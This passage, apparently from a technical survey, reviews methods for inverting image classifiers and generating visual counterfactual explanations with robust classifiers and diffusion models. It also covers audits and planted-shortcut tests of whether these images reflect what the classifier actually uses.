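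If the peculiarities differ between networks, matching several networks at once should cancel them. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers by switching between networks every few steps. With four convolutional networks, even late-layer metamers were recognisable, while those from a single network were not. Matching four codes also puts more constraints on the picture, which might help regardless of any peculiarities. But metamers made with four transformers were still neither recognisable nor natural-looking, so extra constraints are not enough. They judged recognisability by other networks' labels and image quality by automatic measures, without human participants.

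### Inverting robust classifiers

How a network is trained can affect an inversion more than the search method does. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. They adjusted a source photograph, without using an image prior, until its code in the last hidden layer matched that of an unrelated target photograph.

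With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the source, even though its code nearly matched the target's. With the robust classifier, the result took on the target's main visible features, though it was not an exact copy. This happened whichever source was used, including random noise.

One possible reason is that small changes have little effect on a robust classifier's code, so the search must make large ones. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting the L2 distance the search could move from the source. A short move was enough to get close to the target's code in the ordinary network, but in the robust one the search could not get close until the limit was much larger than any perturbation used in training. Training against small perturbations therefore changed how the network represented images that were far apart.

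Both cases used the same network design, layer and search, and neither used a prior or decoder that could have supplied the recognisable content, so the difference must come from training. Engstrom and colleagues say that earlier inversions, by contrast, were not fully faithful to the model because they relied on a prior or a separately trained decoder.

The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier uses everything that the inversion recovers. Engstrom and colleagues' main network only had to sort images into nine broad kinds of animal, yet the inversion also worked for photographs of things outside those classes and for structured random patterns. They take this as a sign that the network has learned general features. It also means that the code contains details that may not be needed to tell the nine kinds of animal apart. A clear picture from a robust classifier also doesn't show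 what an ordinary classifier responds to, because the two have learned different features.

Feather and colleagues later found that people recognised metamers from five adversarially trained networks more easily than those from ordinary networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's image prior to the search on an ordinary AlexNet helped less than adversarial training did. Other networks also recognised the adversarially trained networks' metamers more easily, which suggests that this training removes some of each network's peculiarities. However, late-layer metamers from every network tested were still harder to recognise than photographs.

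A network's robustness to adversarial attacks did not predict how recognisable its metamers were to people. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's. The first filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution to prevent aliasing, while the second began with fixed filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex. Nobody has established what in a network's training or design makes its metamers more recognisable.

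Adversarial training can also make a network too insensitive to changes in an image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to invariance-based adversarial examples than undefended ones. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the same label to every image within a set distance of a training image. If a few pen strokes within that distance turn a 3 into an 8, the network learns to ignore strokes that should change its label. A network can have this flaw even when an inversion looks right to a person.

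### Sampling what a layer ignores

In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) used an invertible network to generate many images for the same code without changing the classifier.

The method first trains an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers, u, and rebuilds the image from it. The classifier has its own code for the same image, z. Because u is enough to rebuild the image, it contains nearly everything in z as well as much that z leaves out. An invertible network, which also receives z, then turns u into another list, v. Training pushes v towards random noise that is independent of z, so that v should hold only what z leaves out.

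A researcher keeps z fixed, draws a random v, runs the invertible network backwards to get u, and rebuilds an image from it. Repeating this with new values of v gives a set of images, and whatever varies among them doesn't affect the classifier's layer. The exact inverse guarantees that no part of u is lost on the way to v and back, but not that a rebuilt image has the code z, which depends on how well the training went. A researcher can check the code by running the image through the classifier.

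Rombach and colleagues compared their pictures with those of Dosovitskiy and Brox, using a standard score for how far a set of images departs from real ones (lower is better). For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Rombach and colleagues' pictures scored 23.6 and Dosovitskiy and Brox's scored 25.2. For its class probabilities, the scores were 27.4 and 352.6, respectively.

Requiring realistic images limits what can be found here too. Rombach and colleagues deliberately sample only images that are likely given their training data, which excludes adversarial examples and the noise-like metamers that Feather and colleagues found. These realistic samples can show that a layer is insensitive to, say, the colour of a background, but they would not reveal most of the invariances peculiar to an individual network.

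Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, applied a similar idea to single units, using an image generator to find varied, realistic pictures that excite a unit to a chosen level. For the "volcano" unit of an AlexNet-like network, pictures at both high and low levels contained volcanoes, but those at high levels had more lava and smoke. Searching only for the image that excites the unit most would not have revealed that difference.

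Rombach and colleagues trained another invertible network to rearrange u into groups of numbers that correspond to named concepts. It learned each concept from pairs of images that share it, such as two smiling faces. A researcher can change one group, such as the one for smiling, rebuild the picture and give it to the original classifier. If the output changes, the edit affected the decision, though the rebuilt picture may differ from the original in more than the smile.

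## Counterfactual images from robust classifiers, diffusion models and feature decoders

Rombach and colleagues could edit a smile and see whether the classifier's output changed, but a person had to choose the smile as the feature to edit. A method for generating counterfactual images has to find the edit itself. The search that Wachter and colleagues ran on law students' records cannot do this when applied to pixels, because the changes it finds are noise.

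Suppose the "zebra" score of a picture of a horse has to rise by 5. Drawing stripes raises the score by 1 per unit of L2 distance, while adding a faint pattern that nobody would notice raises it by 10 per unit. The smallest change that raises the score by 5 combines the two in proportion to their effects, using about 0.5 units of the faint pattern and 0.05 units of stripes. Stripes alone would have taken 5 units, so this change includes only 1% as much striping, and a person still sees a horse.

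To produce realistic counterfactual images, researchers have tried retraining the classifier so that faint patterns matter less, using an image generator to constrain the search, and searching in the classifier's own representation. These methods differ in how much of the final image comes from the classifier.

### A fixed budget and a robust classifier

If training cut the effect of the faint pattern to 0.1 per unit, the shortest route would go 4.95 units towards stripes, and the horse would visibly become a zebra. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, relied on this effect. They also changed the search. Instead of looking for the smallest change that reaches the target class t, they set a budget ε and looked for the image z within it that the classifier most confidently assigns to t:

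maximise p_t(z) over z, subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the search immediately reached very high confidence but added only fine noise. With robust classifiers, cats gained pointed ears, cars gained wheels and deer gained antlers. These features began to appear at an ε of 1.

Their training method, RATIO, extends adversarial training to unrelated pictures, training the network to give every class the same probability for such a picture, even after an attack. The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks. The two robust ones were trained against changes of up to 0.25 in L2 distance, while the test attack could make changes of up to 0.5.

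| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

The two kinds of robust network gave similar counterfactuals for CIFAR-10 photographs. They differed when the search started from an unrelated picture. Adversarially trained networks could then become confident in the class before any strong feature of it was visible. Picture quality was slightly lower with 100 classes. On Restricted ImageNet, misaligned features often made it clear that the pictures were synthetic.

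No other network contributes to these pictures, so every change comes from the classifier and the search. However, a search with a fixed budget can change the image more than is needed to flip the label. If a change of 0.8 is enough and ε is 3, the search keeps adding features until it has used the whole budget, and the final picture does not show which of them flipped the label. Augustin and colleagues reduce this problem by showing results for several budgets side by side.

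The method also needs a robust classifier. As with inversion, the pictures do not show what an ordinary one responds to.

Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, kept the classifier unchanged but measured the distance between images differently. Their perceptual distance also includes changes in a network's intermediate activations. The resulting perturbations concentrate on objects and mostly spare the background, so they can show where a classifier is sensitive. However, they are still too faint to see and therefore cannot show what a different object would look like.

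### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in small steps, learns by predicting the noise that someone has added to photographs. If x₀ is the clean image, the noised version is

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Solving the same equation for x₀, with the model's prediction in place of the true noise, gives an estimate of the clean image at any step.

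Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used such a model to explain ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their method, DVCE, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200. This preserves the general layout but leaves the model free to redraw details.
2. Estimate the clean image and give that to the classifier, which has never seen noisy pictures in training.
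3. Compute the gradient of the target class's log-probability with respect to the noisy image, and the gradient of the L1 distance between the estimate and the original photograph.
4. Rescale both gradients to fixed lengths, subtract the second from the first, and shift the next denoising step in the resulting direction.

The rescaling lets the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, so information about the target class had to come from a classifier.

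This was still not enough for an ordinary classifier. The method changed a Swin transformer's prediction from "ladybug" to "weevil", with 99 percent confidence, while hardly changing the image visibly. A realistic image can evidently still contain an adversarial perturbation, so the generator alone does not solve the problem.

Augustin and colleagues therefore added a robust classifier as a helper. Let v be the gradient from the target classifier, the one they want to explain, and w the gradient from the helper. They draw a cone of directions within 30 degrees of v. If w lies inside the cone, they use w. Otherwise, they use the direction on the cone's surface that is closest to w:

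u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. If v is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1), the result is (0.87, 0.5). For a small step of a given length, this direction raises the target classifier's log-probability at least 87 percent as much as its own gradient would.

By these coefficients, the target classifier contributes most of the direction, but its gradient alone produced almost no visible content. Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1 to 50 degrees and chose 30 to stay as close as possible to the classifier they were explaining. Features of the new class often failed to appear at 15 degrees or less, but appeared in every example at 30 degrees.

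Two further results suggest that the pictures do not just reflect the helper. When Augustin and colleagues combined three ordinary classifiers with three different robust helpers, changing the helper altered the pictures about as much as changing the random noise did. The helpers could still share features that the target classifier lacks. In the second result, the usual helper added text to the image for the class "Granny Smith" when it was explained by itself, but not when it was used to explain a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. At least this feature, then, did not pass from the helper into the images through the cone.

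DVCE also exposed several shortcut features. When the target class was "bee", it added flowers but no bee, because bees in the training photographs usually appear on much larger flowers. When the target was "tench", a kind of fish, it added human faces and hands, because the training photographs show anglers holding up their catch. For "tiger cat", it produced a tiger's face, and the training images for that class include tigers.

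Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with a search limited to a fixed distance from the original image, using a robust classifier, which needs no helper. They measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real ones (lower is better). DVCE scored 17.6 and the search 25.6, but DVCE's images were almost twice as far from the originals in L2 distance. In a small study, 20 researchers found meaningful features of the new class in 62 percent of DVCE's images but judged only 35 percent realistic.

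### Attacking through a filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, kept the adversarial attack and put a diffusion model between the picture and the classifier. Their method, ACE, solves

minimise over x′: loss(F(x′), y′) + λ·d(x, x′)

where F adds a little noise to the picture and then removes it. For faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, F used only the last 5 of 50 noise levels. Denoising removes most faint, fine patterns, so these no longer help the attack. The gradient passes back through the denoising steps, and PGD adjusts x′ towards changes that survive them.

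The filter can also alter details unrelated to the target, such as a person's hair when the target is a smile. ACE therefore compares the result with the original photograph and marks the regions that changed most. It then repeats the last denoising steps, restoring the original outside those regions.

ACE does not need a separate robust classifier, and it takes its search direction from the target classifier. But it attacks the filter and the classifier together, so if the classifier relies on a non-robust feature that the filter removes, the image will not show that feature.

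The filter's settings also affect how often the attack succeeds. To save computation, Jeanneret and colleagues used a shortened denoising process during the attack. Filtering the results with the same shortened process changed the "smile" label in 99.97 percent of cases, but filtering them with the full process changed it in only 93.4 percent. Some of the edits had evidently adapted to the shortened process.

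On faces and traffic scenes, the complete method usually changed at least 95 percent of labels. On ImageNet, ACE changed only 47 percent of labels between "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish horse) with the L1 distance, and 81 percent with L2. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that these rates are lower because the classifier also uses the surroundings, which a small edit to the animal doesn't change.

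They then tested two hypotheses from ACE's edits on real people. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning in the same setting, and the classifier's prediction changed from young to old. Other edits suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. It labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. They tested too few people to show how common these errors are, but no diffusion model had altered the photographs, so the classifier must have been responding to the faces themselves.

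### Replacing the robust helper with a prompt

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, objected to DVCE's robust helper classifier because people might credit the target classifier with features that came from the helper. Their method, ECED, first makes a heatmap of the regions that matter for the original label. The search for a counterfactual may change only the parts of the image where the heatmap is above a threshold.

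The program edits a compressed code of the image, on which the diffusion model Stable Diffusion operates. In each round, the model redraws the region, the classifier evaluates the new picture, and the program sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the region before using it to adjust the code. This prevents the search from flipping the label with a weak perturbation spread over the whole picture, so it has to make larger changes to the object. A small enough step still lowers the loss as long as some of the gradient remains, because the remaining gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the full one.

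ECED changed at least 98.5 percent of ResNet50's labels in each of three pairs of ImageNet classes, while the L2 version of ACE changed between 81 and 97 percent. ECED's images also had lower FID scores. The comparison with DVCE is less informative because Luu and colleagues ran DVCE on a different classifier. A stricter threshold confined the changes to a smaller region but reduced the share of changed labels from 100 to 95 percent in a sample of 100 images.

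Even without the robust classifier, some information about the new class comes from outside the target classifier, because Stable Diffusion also receives a text prompt naming that class. Given the prompt "zebra", a generator can draw stripes whether or not the target classifier uses them to recognize zebras, and the classifier will probably still classify the image as a zebra because zebras do have stripes. DVCE had avoided this problem by using a diffusion model trained without labels. *FiRe* (2026), which proposes another diffusion method, notes that several recent methods depend on prompts or other guidance beyond the target classifier.

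### Confining the edit

Methods from 2026 mostly try to make the edits smaller and faster to compute. *MaskDiME* (2026) builds masks from the classifier's gradients to limit where a diffusion model may change the image, and requires no extra training. Oueslati and colleagues let a user switch named concepts on or off while the diffusion model generates the image. They report that their edits flipped labels at least as often as edits from methods that use a classifier trained on noisy images, and stayed closer to the original.

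*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conflict between the classifier and the generator. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network gives the direction from noise towards a realistic image at every moment. The method starts from a code that is 60 percent photograph and 40 percent noise, then follows this direction for 20 steps.

At each step, the classifier supplies a direction u that would raise the target class's probability, and the generator supplies its own direction v. If u and v point partly in opposite directions, the method splits u into a part along v and a part perpendicular to v. It keeps the perpendicular part and shrinks the opposing part, shrinking it more when the conflict is stronger. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (−1, 3), the cosine of the angle between them is −0.32, so the method removes 63 percent of the opposing part and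 uses (−0.37, 3). If the cosine is −0.5 or below, the method removes the opposing part entirely.

The method can edit only the region selected by a heatmap for the target class, and it copies everything else from the original photograph. The table shows results for changing the "smile" label on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that FID gives better scores to methods that leave most pixels unchanged, so they introduced split FID, which compares the edited images with photographs of other people.

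| Method | FID | Split FID | Similarity to the original face | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeanneret and colleagues, L1 | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 95.0% |
| Luu and colleagues | 7.56 | 24.9 | 0.90 | not given |
| *MaskDiME* | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 99.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 99.6% |

The first and last rows differ by about a third in FID but only a seventh in split FID. The scores for Luu and colleagues also come from a different classifier. The gain in speed is clearer because the method of Zeng and colleagues ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME on the same hardware.

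Here, the classifier determines where the edit goes and steers it towards the target class, while the generator limits which changes take effect. Discarding the part of a change that conflicts with the generator helps keep the image realistic, but may also remove evidence of a feature that the classifier uses and the generator treats as unrealistic.

### When a shortcut counts as an artefact

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, restrict what the edit can change rather than where it can change the image. They want to change features that cause the label and leave alone those that only accompany it. In their traffic sign example, the edit should change the message but not the shape.

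They train another network to split the classifier's representation into a causal part and a spurious part, assuming that the two are independent. An auxiliary classifier then learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone. During an attack like ACE's, a penalty discourages changes to the image that alter the auxiliary classifier's output.

The method changed 97.9 percent of "smile" labels on CelebA-HQ, compared with 77.5 percent for ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues had reported at least 95 percent for ACE on the same task, so part of the gap may come from how Qiao and colleagues ran ACE. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the new method changed between 83 and 100 percent of labels, and ACE between 77 and 80 percent.

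In Qiao and colleagues' test on CelebA smiles, a stronger penalty steadily reduced the share of labels that changed. They conclude that many of the earlier successes depended on shortcuts. If so, the classifier uses those shortcuts, and a method that suppresses them gives a more plausible but less faithful explanation.

In one of Qiao and colleagues' examples, ACE sometimes put dark patches on young women's chins when it made them look "old". They treat the patches as artefacts and trace them to a correlation between beards and age among men. But if the classifier has learned that correlation, the patches are a clue to how it judges age, and an auditor would want to see them. The penalty is more useful to someone who wants to know whether any change to the causal features could flip the label.

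What counts as causal also depends on the helper networks. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o score the images, partly on whether the changes were causally relevant, and it gave theirs higher scores than ACE's on seven of eight datasets. GPT-4o had no access to the classifier, so it could judge only whether the changes looked sensible.

### Reflecting a representation across the boundary

All these methods compute their edits by sending gradients back through the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* avoids this when generating an explanation. Its method, Mirror-CFE, calculates how the classifier's last representation would have to look for a different decision, and a trained decoder turns that representation into an image. This decoding is a form of inversion, applied to a representation that the original image did not produce.

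In the networks it uses, each class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last representation, z. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat, and the shortest way across it follows from a formula. Let w be the target class's weights minus the original class's weights, and b the difference between their constant terms. The new representation is

z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b) · w/‖w‖²

At k = 0.5, z_k lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of z on the other side. (The paper prints ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖², which gives the same point only if w has length 1.)

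The two-pixel classifier illustrates this if a and b now stand for the two numbers in a representation. The starting point (1, 1) has a score of −1. The boundary point is (1.4, 1.2), the same one DeepFool's formula gave, and the reflection is (1.8, 1.4), with a score of 1. The probability of "yes" rises from 27 percent at the start to 50 percent at the boundary and 73 percent at the reflection. With more than two classes, the other scores also affect the probabilities, so the method searches numerically for a representation that swaps the two probabilities.

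The decoder has to turn every point on this path into an image. The classifier stays fixed, and several penalties train the decoder:

- The classifier should give the image the probabilities calculated for z_k.
- The image's own representation should match z_k.
- A second network should be unable to tell the image from a real photograph.
- The decoder should reproduce real photographs from their own representations.

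The researchers also tried penalizing the new image's pixel distance from the original, but the decoder learned to produce adversarial examples, adding imperceptible noise to a visibly unchanged picture. They replaced this penalty with what they call a triangulation loss. If z_k is twice as far from a real image of the target class as from the original, the decoded picture should also be roughly twice as far in pixels, with the ratio kept within 20 percent.

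This worked for small pictures, but larger ones came out blurred because the last representation lacked fine detail. The researchers therefore sent detail from the classifier's earlier layers directly to the decoder, and added a module that edits this detail in the regions that a heatmap marks as important for either class. Much of the sharp detail in the final picture thus bypassed the representation that the method reflects. On CelebA-HQ, the complete system changed 94 percent of labels, compared with only 3 percent when the detail was passed on unedited.

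The researchers tested the method on digits, clothing, blood cells and faces with open or closed mouths. To detect adversarial noise, they blurred each counterfactual and checked whether the classifier still gave the target label. The table shows how often it did, for both the first image to flip the label along the path and the full reflection. C3LT is an earlier method that changes the latent code of a separate image generator.

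| Dataset | First flip | Full reflection | C3LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| Clothing | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| Blood cells | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Faces | 87% | 89% | 81% |

One weakness of the blur test is that a pattern can survive blurring and still mean nothing to a person. The researchers describe most of the first-flip images they display for clothing, and the one for blood cells, as adversarial, yet 99 percent of first flips in both datasets passed. Visible features of the new class usually appeared only further along the path.

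The triangulation loss also made little measurable difference. Without it, the share of clothing images that passed the blur test fell from 96 to 92 percent at the full reflection but rose slightly for images before that point.

The path can still be informative. When a T-shirt became a pullover, its sleeves were already longer at the first flip. In a 4 that the classifier had mistaken for a 9, the top bent upwards when k was nearly 0.8, and the probability of 4 rose sharply. A coat that the classifier had mistaken for a shirt lost its checked pattern on the way to "coat", and many shirts in that dataset are checked.

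The paper measures faithfulness by comparing the intended probability of the target class with the probability the classifier gives it for the finished picture. The average difference was between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points on the three non-face datasets. This shows that the decoder learned to meet one of its training goals and that, judged by the classifier's output, the picture is close to a pre-image of the reflected code, but not that the classifier uses the visible change.

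The classifier's weights determine the reflected representation, but the decoder determines which of the images with that representation is shown. For example, the decoder may add sleeves because pullovers in its training images have them, while the classifier responds to a change in texture that came with the sleeves.

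## Tests of whether explanation images show what a classifier uses

A picture of a T-shirt with added sleeves cannot show whether the sleeves changed the classifier's label to "pullover", so researchers have looked for other evidence. They have given edited images to other classifiers, planted shortcut features in training data so that they knew what a classifier had learned to use, and asked people what they had learned from the images.

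### An audit of 92,400 images

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) counted failures as well as successes, whereas papers on counterfactual images often show a few hand-picked successes. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of six classes and steered every photograph towards 11 target classes, using four versions of a diffusion method based on DVCE. Doing this for seven classifiers produced 92,400 images. The classifiers included a robust ResNet50 and, as a control, an untrained AlexNet with random weights.

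They recommend two measures of success. Target accuracy is the share of generated images that the classifier under study assigns to the target class. Oracle target accuracy is the share that a different classifier, the oracle, assigns to that class. If the classifier under study labels 90 of 100 edited cheetah images "leopard" but the oracle labels only 30 of the 100 that way, target accuracy is 90 percent and oracle target accuracy is 30 percent. The oracle is meant to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, which are misclassified by Freiesleben's definition.

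The table gives results for closely related classes, such as cheetah and leopard, with ranges covering the different judges. The last two columns give results without cone projection, the step that turns the classifier's gradient towards that of a robust helper.

| Classifier under study | Target accuracy | Oracle target accuracy | Target accuracy, no cone | Oracle target accuracy, no cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
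| Robust ResNet50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| U-Net trained on noisy images | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR (features learned without labels) | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

The method changed the predictions of every trained classifier except SimCLR 84 to 99 percent of the time. The robust classifier was the only one for which every judge usually saw the new class. Without the helper, the method still changed the ordinary AlexNet's prediction almost every time, but the judges saw the new class in at most a tenth of the images. The diffusion model alone did not prevent adversarial examples, as Augustin and colleagues had already found with DVCE.

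The random network is the most revealing case because it never assigned an image to the target class, yet the judges saw that class in about a fifth of the images made to explain it. Such images almost disappeared when Väth and colleagues removed the helper, so the helper must have produced what the judges saw. Väth and colleagues propose discarding any image that doesn't change the decision of the classifier under study. This would remove every image made for the random network, but it would not show which parts of a successful image came from the helper.

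Other changes to the set-up also had large effects. When the classifier received the noisy image instead of an estimate of the clean one, target accuracy fell from 95 to 37 percent for ConvNeXt and from 90 to 35 percent for Swin. When the target class was less closely related to the original, such as guacamole for a cheetah, the judges accepted only 45 to 54 percent of the robust classifier's images, and Väth and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals for such classes are useful at all.

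They also argue that a low oracle target accuracy should not count against the method. If a classifier relies on features that have little to do with the class, a faithful counterfactual will change those features, and the judges will not assign the image to the target class. This is correct, but an edit that nobody can see tells a person very little about those features. The robust classifier's images also differed more from the originals on a measure of visible difference, scoring 0.38 compared with 0.29 to 0.32 for the other classifiers whose decisions the method usually flipped, so some of its advantage may come from larger edits.

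### Classifiers as substitutes for people

The audit used networks as judges in place of human viewers, and these judges can be wrong in both directions. With cone projection, ConvNeXt gave the target label to 64 percent of the images made to explain Swin, but the robust network did so for only 30 percent. Without cone projection, the figures were 28 and 1 percent. ConvNeXt and Swin are both large, accurate networks and may have learned many of the same features. Adversarial examples often transfer between such networks, so ConvNeXt's agreement may reflect a shared non-robust feature rather than a visible leopard. The robust network is not an independent judge either, because it was also the helper.

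A judge can also reject a good image. AlexNet labels only 63 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, yet it accepted 72 percent of the robust classifier's images. A score of about 70 percent may therefore be close to the highest that real photographs of the target classes would get from some of these judges, but the audit does not include that comparison.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) proposed using a judge in this way but warned that the score could reflect the judge more than the classifier. In its experiments, realistic counterfactuals scored better than tiny adversarial changes. Its version of the score counts an image only if both the classifier and the judge choose the target class, so the random network would have scored zero.

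Automatic scores are also poor at predicting what people think of an explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactuals for tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The participants judged whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Of seven automatic measures, only one had a correlation above 0.1 with the combined ratings, at 0.31, and it was not the score from a second classifier. The study was too small to detect weak relationships, and a person can recognise the new class without finding the explanation satisfying. Still, the results don't support using a second classifier's score as a substitute for human judgement.

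Judges trained on the same data as the classifier being explained have a further weakness, because they may have learned the same shortcuts. When the target was "bee", DVCE added flowers but no bee. A judge that had also learned to associate bees with flowers might classify the picture as "bee". To catch this, a researcher needs to know the right answer independently of any classifier trained on those photographs.

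### Realistic edits that still mislead

Planting a shortcut in the training data provides such an answer. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets of this kind. In the first, a copyright tag in the corner of a face photograph tended to accompany a smile. In the second, the label depended on the brightness of a small square, which the much larger background usually matched. In the third, which contained patches of tissue, all the cancerous patches came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another.

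Some researchers argue that a realistic edit can still be adversarial. A generative model can rule out edits that look like static, but a classifier's score may also rise and fall erratically among realistic images.

For example, suppose s measures how far an edit has darkened the hair, from 0 to 1, and a classifier's score for "blond" is 1 − 2s, except between s = 0.10 and s = 0.12, where it drops to −0.5. Every picture along this path is realistic, and the nearest one with a new label is at s = 0.10, where the hair has hardly changed. Averaging the score over a window 0.2 wide nearly removes the dip. The averaged score is 0.65 at the dip's centre and does not reach zero until s = 0.5, where the hair is visibly darker.

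Averaging a real classifier's gradients like this would take too much computation, so Bender and colleagues train a smoother copy of the classifier. The copy replaces rectifiers with smoother functions and learns to match the original's outputs on altered training images, including adversarial images and blends of two pictures. Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer, follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model. After each step, it restores the parts of the photograph that have changed little. It stops only when the original classifier's decision flips. It then searches again with the earlier changes locked, so a second counterfactual must alter something else.

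### Repairing the classifier

A counterfactual that exposes a shortcut should help someone remove it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) describes a procedure in which a teacher compares each photograph with its counterfactual and decides whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the counterfactual goes into the training set with the photograph's original label. For example, a search for "not blond" might turn a blond woman into a blond man. The teacher labels the new picture "blond", and retraining on many such pictures weakens the link between hair colour and sex.

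The teacher can be a person, but judging thousands of images by hand is slow, so most large experiments need a substitute. One option is a network trained on data without the shortcut, so that it doesn't share the classifier's bias.

In Freiesleben's terms, the picture of the blond man is adversarial because the classifier gets it wrong, but it clearly shows what the classifier was using. The dark chin patches that Qiao and colleagues treated as artefacts could be useful in the same way. A teacher could label a picture of a young woman with such patches "young" and add it to the training data.

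The 2025 comparison of methods used this procedure with a simulated teacher that knew the right answers. The gain is the percentage by which retraining reduced the classifier's errors on unbiased test images, so a fall from 40 errors to 30 is a gain of 25 percent. The table compares the smooth explorer with ACE, the earlier method that attacks the classifier through a diffusion filter. The fourth column shows how often a flip also worked on another copy of the classifier, trained from different random weights.

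| Data and classifier | Method | Labels changed | Second copy also flipped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with a tag, ResNet18 | ACE | 34% | 56% | 38% |
| | Smooth explorer | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| Faces with a tag, vision transformer | ACE | 59% | 55% | 16% |
| | Smooth explorer | 66.5% | 64% | 31% |
| Squares, ResNet18 | ACE | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| | Smooth explorer | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Tissue, ResNet18 | ACE | 56.5% | 29% | 7% |
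| | Smooth explorer | 53% | 100% | 22% |

Methods that flipped many labels did not always produce useful explanations. DiME, an older diffusion method, flipped the labels of 93 percent of the tissue patches, but retraining on its images slightly increased the number of errors. On the squares, it flipped 32 percent of the labels but almost never changed the background, the feature the classifier mainly used.

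The smooth explorer's most discouraging result was on tissue, where it had the highest gain of the four methods compared but more than three-quarters of the errors remained.

### Explaining a smoothed copy

Without the smoothed copy, the explorer flipped only 2 percent of the labels on the squares, so smoothing helped the search find an answer at all. Bender and colleagues say that the other methods got stuck on flat stretches or in small dips of the classifier's score. Using a smoothed copy to escape such places is a reasonable way to search, and the original classifier still determines whether the label has changed.

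The copy affects which answer the search finds. Training it on adversarial images should make it less sensitive to faint patterns than the original classifier. If the original relies on such a pattern, the search is unlikely to change it and will look for a broader change that also flips the label. The resulting image shows something the classifier responds to, but may leave out what it is most sensitive to. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that these faint patterns can carry real information about an image's class, so an explanation can't always safely ignore them.

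The test with a second copy does not settle this. Bender and colleagues made that copy from the same original and say that it differs in its random starting weights. A search guided by one smoothed copy has an advantage if the test uses another smoothed copy. A change that depends on the original's particular weights would also fail the test, even though it would reveal something true about the original.

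The improvement from repair is better evidence because it comes from retraining the original classifier and testing it on unbiased images. It shows that the pictures revealed a large shortcut well enough for a teacher to correct it, but it cannot show that they revealed everything the classifier used.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) extends planted-shortcut tests to other kinds of model and data. It uses six datasets with known shortcuts. For one of them, the researchers selected lifeboat photographs so that jets of water would predict the label. They describe finding the water jets afterwards as a check on their ranking of features, not as a discovery.

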